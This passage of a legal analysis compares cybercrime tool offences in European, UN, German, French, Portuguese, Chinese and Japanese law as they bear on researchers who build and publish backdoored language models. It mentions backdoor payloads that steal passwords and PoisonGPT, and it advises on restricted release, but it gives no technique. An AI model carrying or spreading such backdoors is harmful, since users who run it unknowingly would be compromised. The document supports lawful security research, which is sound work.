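In 2013 the European Union built on the treaty with a directive that sets minimum rules for its members' criminal law. *Section 42*, a British explanatory note, quotes the directive's Article 7 in full. The article resembles the Budapest text but covers only a "computer programme" and access data, where the treaty uses the term "device". A defendant with a file of weights therefore has a slightly better argument that the file isn't covered. The directive also doesn't require members to punish mere possession, and it lets them leave out minor cases.

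The recitals of *Directive 2013/40/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) help researchers more than the article itself. According to them, a tool may have been made for a legitimate purpose even if it is "particularly suitable" for an attack. The directive requires direct intent, as the treaty does, to avoid criminalising people who make tools for such purposes. A case may count as minor if the risk to computers or data is insignificant, as it would be for most models with inert payloads.

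The directive also recommends that member states try to provide lawful ways to find and report security gaps, but this recommendation does not cover distributing tools. Member states have responded to it very differently, and the directive does not stop them from passing stricter tool offences.

### The United Nations convention

The UN General Assembly adopted a worldwide cybercrime treaty in December 2024. Its Article 11, as published in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), copies most of the Budapest article, including the primary-purpose test, the intent requirement and the exclusion for authorised testing. It adds "obtaining" to the list of acts, and adds access credentials and electronic signatures to the list of access data.

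Article 21(8) of the treaty leaves legal defences to each country, so the treaty neither requires nor prevents a defence for security research. Under Article 21(3), countries must try to use their discretion over prosecutions to make law enforcement as effective as possible and to deter offences. Governments could reconcile this duty with lenient policies towards researchers, but it doesn't support those policies.

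The UN cybercrime treaty isn't in force and won't be until 90 days after the 40th ratification. In July 2026 the United Nations' official record, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, listed 79 signatories but only three parties: Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam. *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, in the Dutch government database Overheid.nl, shows 16 more signatures by 25 September, including India's and Indonesia's, for a total of 95. Diario Libre's *Convención de las Naciones Unidas contra el Ciberdelito* (2026) gave the same total on 6 November, still with three ratifications. China, France, Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom have signed, but neither the UN list nor the Dutch one includes Japan or the United States.

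Azerbaijan's reservation to Article 11 shows how much the article's application could vary between countries. It treats most breaches as lesser violations instead of crimes if they are minor and pose no danger to society. They become crimes only if they cause serious harm.

Some governments want to add new offences to the treaty through a supplementary protocol, although no one has used the treaty yet. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes their proposals. Russia's would create an offence for the criminal use of AI and a catch-all offence for other intentional, unlawful acts that do substantial harm through computer systems. China's would allow companies that provide technical support to be held liable if they "should have known" that criminals were using their services. If negotiators adopted that standard and courts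 applied it to model hubs, hubs would have good reason to remove even clearly labelled backdoored models.

The EU, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand have urged restraint. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the existing treaty can already apply to crimes committed with AI. As of 25 November 2026, these were only proposals, and governments had not even agreed on the procedural rules for meetings of the treaty's parties.

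### Germany: the purpose of the program

Germany adopted its tool offence, section 202c of the Criminal Code, in 2007. It covers anyone who prepares certain computer crimes by making, obtaining, selling, distributing or otherwise making accessible passwords, other security codes, or programs whose purpose is to commit such a crime. These crimes are spying on protected data and intercepting data, and other sections extend the offence to altering data and computer sabotage. The maximum sentence was one year in 2009 and is now two.

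Security professionals feared from the start that the section would make their ordinary tools illegal. Stuckenberg, in an expert statement to the German parliament on the draft, warned that people can commit these crimes with harmless everyday programs, so suitability for crime must not be enough to make a program illegal. The government replied that the word "purpose" already excluded dual-use tools, but it had also said that the section could cover a program even if crime was only one of its purposes. Parliament's legal committee settled on the narrower Budapest test, under which the program must be designed primarily for crime.

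Several people challenged the section in the Federal Constitutional Court. In BVerfG (2009), one complainant ran a company that broke into clients' computers with their permission, sometimes using malware from anonymous hacker forums. Another, a computer science professor in Berlin, gave his students security tools and posted them on his website, where anyone could download them. He taught students not to attack other people's computers but believed a few did, and some cases had been reported to him.

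The court declined to hear the complaints, but its reasons narrowed the offence considerably. According to the headnotes in the law journal *HRRS*, someone must have developed or modified the program intending to use it for one of the listed crimes, and that intention must be outwardly visible. Even a program especially suitable for crime isn't covered if nobody made it for that purpose. Dual-use tools, such as the network scanner the professor distributed, therefore fall outside the section.

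For programs that *are* made for crime, such as the malware from the forums, the supplier's own state of mind matters. German law is stricter here than the Budapest template because, under the headnotes, conditional intent is enough: the person recognises a crime as possible and accepts that it may happen. People may still obtain such malware or pass it on to test a system with its owner's consent, even if others who use the same source are probably criminals.

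This reasoning helps a researcher who trains a backdoor in order to study it. The researcher never meant to use the model for a crime, and a clear label, a published paper and an inert payload make the real purpose visible. A password-stealing payload would make that purpose much less obvious. The BVerfG also stresses in its headnotes that courts may not stretch a criminal offence beyond its wording. Section 202c covers "computer programs", and a defendant could reasonably argue that weights alone are not a program. That argument would be weaker if the researcher supplied the weights with software that turned them into a working agent.

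Legal uncertainty remains a common complaint. *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026) sets out the position of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's main association of computer scientists, which has opposed the tool offence since 2007. The paper draws on three workshops and several interviews with experts from security research, the car industry and digital rights groups. It argues that the law fails to distinguish people who look for flaws to report them from people who want to do damage. Many volunteers are therefore afraid to contact companies directly, and report flaws through a government agency or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association.

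Their best-known example is an IT specialist who was convicted after he found a serious flaw in Modern Solution's e-commerce software and checked it without permission. Like most of the complaints in the paper, that case was about access to a protected system, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat someone who distributes a model.

*Zeit zu handeln*, a summary from the Gesellschaft für Informatik dated 25 August 2026, calls for legalising ethical hacking and improving the system for reporting flaws. It names Poland and Belgium as models. Germany's governing parties promised legal certainty for security research in their coalition agreement, but the association was still waiting for a reform. Britain's CyberUp Campaign, however, lists Germany among the countries that have already secured such protection, according to Computer Weekly. The association's account is more detailed and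 closer to the source. A 2024 draft bill that would have protected researchers from the access offence lapsed when the previous government collapsed, which may explain the confusion.

### France: a research exception that covers supply

In France, Article 323-3-1 of the Penal Code makes it an offence to import, possess, offer, transfer or make available, without a legitimate reason, equipment, a program or "any data" designed or specially adapted for a computer offence. Parliament created the offence in 2004 and added research and computer security as examples of legitimate reasons in 2013. The penalty is the same as for the offence that the tool would help someone commit.

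Because the French article refers to data, it is difficult to argue that weights, adapters or poisoned datasets fall outside it. It also covers possession, so a researcher in Lyon who keeps a password-stealing model on a laptop needs a legitimate reason for having it, even if nobody else has a copy. A documented research project should easily be enough.

Open publication carries more legal risk. On 27 October 2009 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, upheld the conviction of a man who ran a security consultancy and had published working exploits publicly on its website. The trial court had acquitted him, but an appeal court in Montpellier convicted him and fined him €1,000. He argued that he wanted to inform people about security flaws. The judges replied that, as an expert, he knew some readers would be looking for material to use in attacks.

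The court inferred criminal intent because the consultant had knowingly done what the article forbids, without a legitimate reason. It didn't require proof that he wanted anyone to attack a computer. This threshold is much lower than the direct intent in the Budapest Convention, and it weakens the argument that a warning label protects the uploader. A researcher who writes in an ethics section that the weights are dangerous, and then posts them for everyone, would be in a similar position.

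The ruling predates the exception's wording about research, so a court might be more sympathetic now. But the law already allowed legitimate reasons in 2009, and the court counted it against the consultant that anyone could get the exploits. Giving a harmful model only to vetted researchers would fit the exception much better. The fine was also small, and unlike a newly released backdoored model, the exploits worked against software that people were already using.

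France also protects people who report a flaw in good faith to its national cybersecurity agency and to no one else. The agency can keep their identity confidential and does not have to refer them to prosecutors. This helps someone who has found a suspicious model on a hub, but it doesn't cover publishing a copy of the model.

### Portugal: protection for finding other people's flaws

In December 2025 Portugal adopted Decree-Law 125/2025, which protects some good-faith security research from prosecution even if the system's owner hasn't given permission. To qualify, according to Computer Weekly, researchers may act only to find vulnerabilities and must report them immediately. They may not install malware or try to take a service offline. They must respect any data they come across and delete it within 10 days of the flaw being fixed.

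The decree put these rules into a new article 8-A of the country's Cybercrime Law. The article also requires that researchers be looking for vulnerabilities they didn't create, which almost rules out backdoor demonstrations. Someone who trains a backdoor into a model has created the vulnerability, so the exemption wouldn't protect them if they distributed the model.

Portugal's Cybercrime Law also has a tool offence. It punishes people who unlawfully produce or spread programs, code or other data intended for unauthorised access, and it has similar rules for damage and sabotage. The wording is broad enough to cover model weights. Because the tool offence for access is in the same article as unlawful access, a lawyer might argue that article 8-A protects some suppliers. That article's conditions make the argument weak for uploads, since posting a harmful model does not identify a flaw in anyone's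 system.

The reform is therefore much more useful to a researcher who discovers a backdoored model running in a company's product. They could test the product within the stated limits and report the problem. The British campaigners who cite Portugal as an example to follow are right that its law helps this kind of work, but copying it would do little for researchers who publish backdoored models.

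### China: permission to publish

Chinese law regulates publication itself. Rules from three government bodies, including the Ministry of Public Security, have covered flaws in "network products" (hardware and software) since 1 September 2021. Anyone who finds such a flaw may not normally publish it before the supplier has provided a fix. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the matter with the supplier and report to the authorities. When they publish, they must release a repair or preventive measure at the same time.

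The rules also forbid publishing or providing programs and tools made specifically to exploit these flaws for activities that endanger network security. They contain no general exception for research. People also may not give undisclosed information about a flaw to organisations or individuals abroad, except to the product's supplier.

A backdoor demonstration may not fall under these rules. A Chinese researcher who repeated Mada's experiment could argue that it revealed a general weakness in how models learn, not a vulnerability in a network product. The argument would fail if the researcher had found a backdoor in a model that a company was distributing. The ban on early publication could then last a long time, because the company might have no fix except to withdraw the model.

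In serious cases, Article 285 of China's Criminal Law punishes people who provide programs or tools made specifically to break into computers or take control of them. It also applies to people who supply ordinary programs knowing that the recipient will use them for that purpose. The usual maximum sentence is three years in prison, rising to seven in especially serious cases.

### Japan: programs that act against the user's intention

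Japan's offence is unusual because it focuses on the person who runs the program. Article 168-2 of the Penal Code, added in 2011, applies to anyone who creates or provides a program that gives a computer wrongful commands, either making it act against its user's intention or stopping it from doing what the user intends. The creator or provider must intend the program to run on someone else's computer and have no legitimate reason for creating or providing it. The maximum penalty is three years in prison or a fine of ¥500,000. The article also covers written records of such commands, including source code.

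That description closely matches a disguised backdoor, because someone who installs PoisonGPT or a renamed coding model gets behaviour they neither want nor know about. A model labelled as backdoored is different, because the people who run it intend to see the backdoor work. When the offence was new, Japan's Ministry of Justice explained that it wouldn't cover people who make viruses to test security software on their own computers, or on other people's with consent.

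The Supreme Court limited the offence further on 20 January 2022. A web designer had used a script called Coinhive on his music website to generate cryptocurrency with visitors' processors, without telling them. A district court acquitted him, the Tokyo High Court fined him ¥100,000, and the Supreme Court restored the acquittal. It agreed that the script acted against users' intentions, but held that the commands must also be *wrongful*, judged by what society can accept. The script had little effect on visitors' computers and wasn't very different from online advertising, which also uses their processing power to earn money for a website.

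By that standard, an inert payload would often be lawful even if it surprised somebody. An extra comment in a program, for example, does less to a computer than Coinhive did. Mada's line in the Linux kernel is harder to judge, because users expect a repair tool not to add unexplained code to an operating system. A payload that steals passwords would clearly be wrongful. The ruling doesn't settle whether weights give a computer "commands". A defendant could argue that the weights only influence the text a model produces, although this would be less convincing if the text was a command that an agent immediately ran.

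### The rules compared

| Law | What it forbids | Mental state | Is research excepted? | Does the exception cover supplying a tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest and UN conventions (templates) | Making or supplying devices or programs designed primarily for computer crime; supplying access data | Direct intent that someone will use them for a crime | Yes, if the purpose isn't criminal | Yes |
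| EU directive (template) | Making or supplying programs designed primarily for computer crime; supplying access data | Direct intent | No separate exception in the tool article, but non-criminal purposes fall outside it | Yes, in effect |
| Germany | Making, obtaining or supplying programs whose purpose is computer crime; the same for security codes | At least conditional intent | Not by name, but the purpose and intent tests exclude most research | Yes, in effect |
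| France | Possessing or supplying programs or data designed or specially adapted for computer crime | Knowledge, with no legitimate reason | Yes, by name | Yes, but open posting is risky |
| Portugal | Making or spreading programs or data intended for computer crime | Intent | Yes, under strict conditions | Hardly ever; it is meant for testing systems |
| China | Publishing flaws before a fix; supplying tools made specifically for attacks | The 2021 rules state none for most publication bans | No general exception | No |
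| Japan | Making or supplying programs that wrongfully act against users' intentions | Purpose of running them on other people's computers | Through the "legitimate reason" test | Yes, if recipients know what they are running |

The exceptions researchers have campaigned for most, like Portugal's, protect people who enter systems without permission. Germany's and Japan's older rules about purpose and intent are more useful to someone releasing a model. France has the clearest exception for supplying tools, but a court decision there shows its limits.

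### Downloads and teams that cross borders

A public upload is available in all of these countries at once. Suppose colleagues in Munich, Lyon, Shanghai and Osaka build the password-leaking model and post it, clearly labelled, on a hub run by an American company. Even if the upload happens in Munich, a French prosecutor can treat an offence as committed in France if one of its elements took place there. The colleague in Lyon may have supplied that element by preparing the files or approving the release. Someone in another country might then download the model and misuse it.

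More than one country may be able to prosecute. Under Article 22 of the UN treaty, each party would have to establish jurisdiction over offences committed on its own territory, and could also do so for offences committed by or against its nationals. If several countries investigated the same conduct, their authorities would consult one another "as appropriate", but the treaty has no rule for which country takes priority. Within the EU, a separate 2009 decision helps authorities to coordinate such cases, but it doesn't remove the differences between French and German law on the upload. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so people who travel are less protected than those who stay at home.

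The team also has to consider transfers between its own members, which researchers rarely think of as supply. When the Munich researcher sends the weights to Lyon, the colleague there imports and possesses them under French law, and should have a record of the research purpose. If the project involves an undisclosed flaw in a company's product, the Chinese rules may forbid the Shanghai member from telling foreign co-authors about it. The team needs to find this out before the work starts, because even an email between co-authors can break the rule.

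The safest arrangement is to design the release for the strictest law that applies to any team member. For this team, the public version would contain an inert payload. One member would hold the harmful version and give it only to vetted researchers, after a Chinese lawyer had confirmed that the Shanghai colleague could take part. Keeping the weights on one computer and letting the others work on them remotely would reduce transfers, but it wouldn't remove a co-author's responsibility for a joint decision to publish.

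When the team vets applicants, it can also warn them that their own country's law may apply to receiving the file. For example, an applicant in France would need a legitimate reason to possess the model, even if a colleague in Munich sent it without breaking German law.
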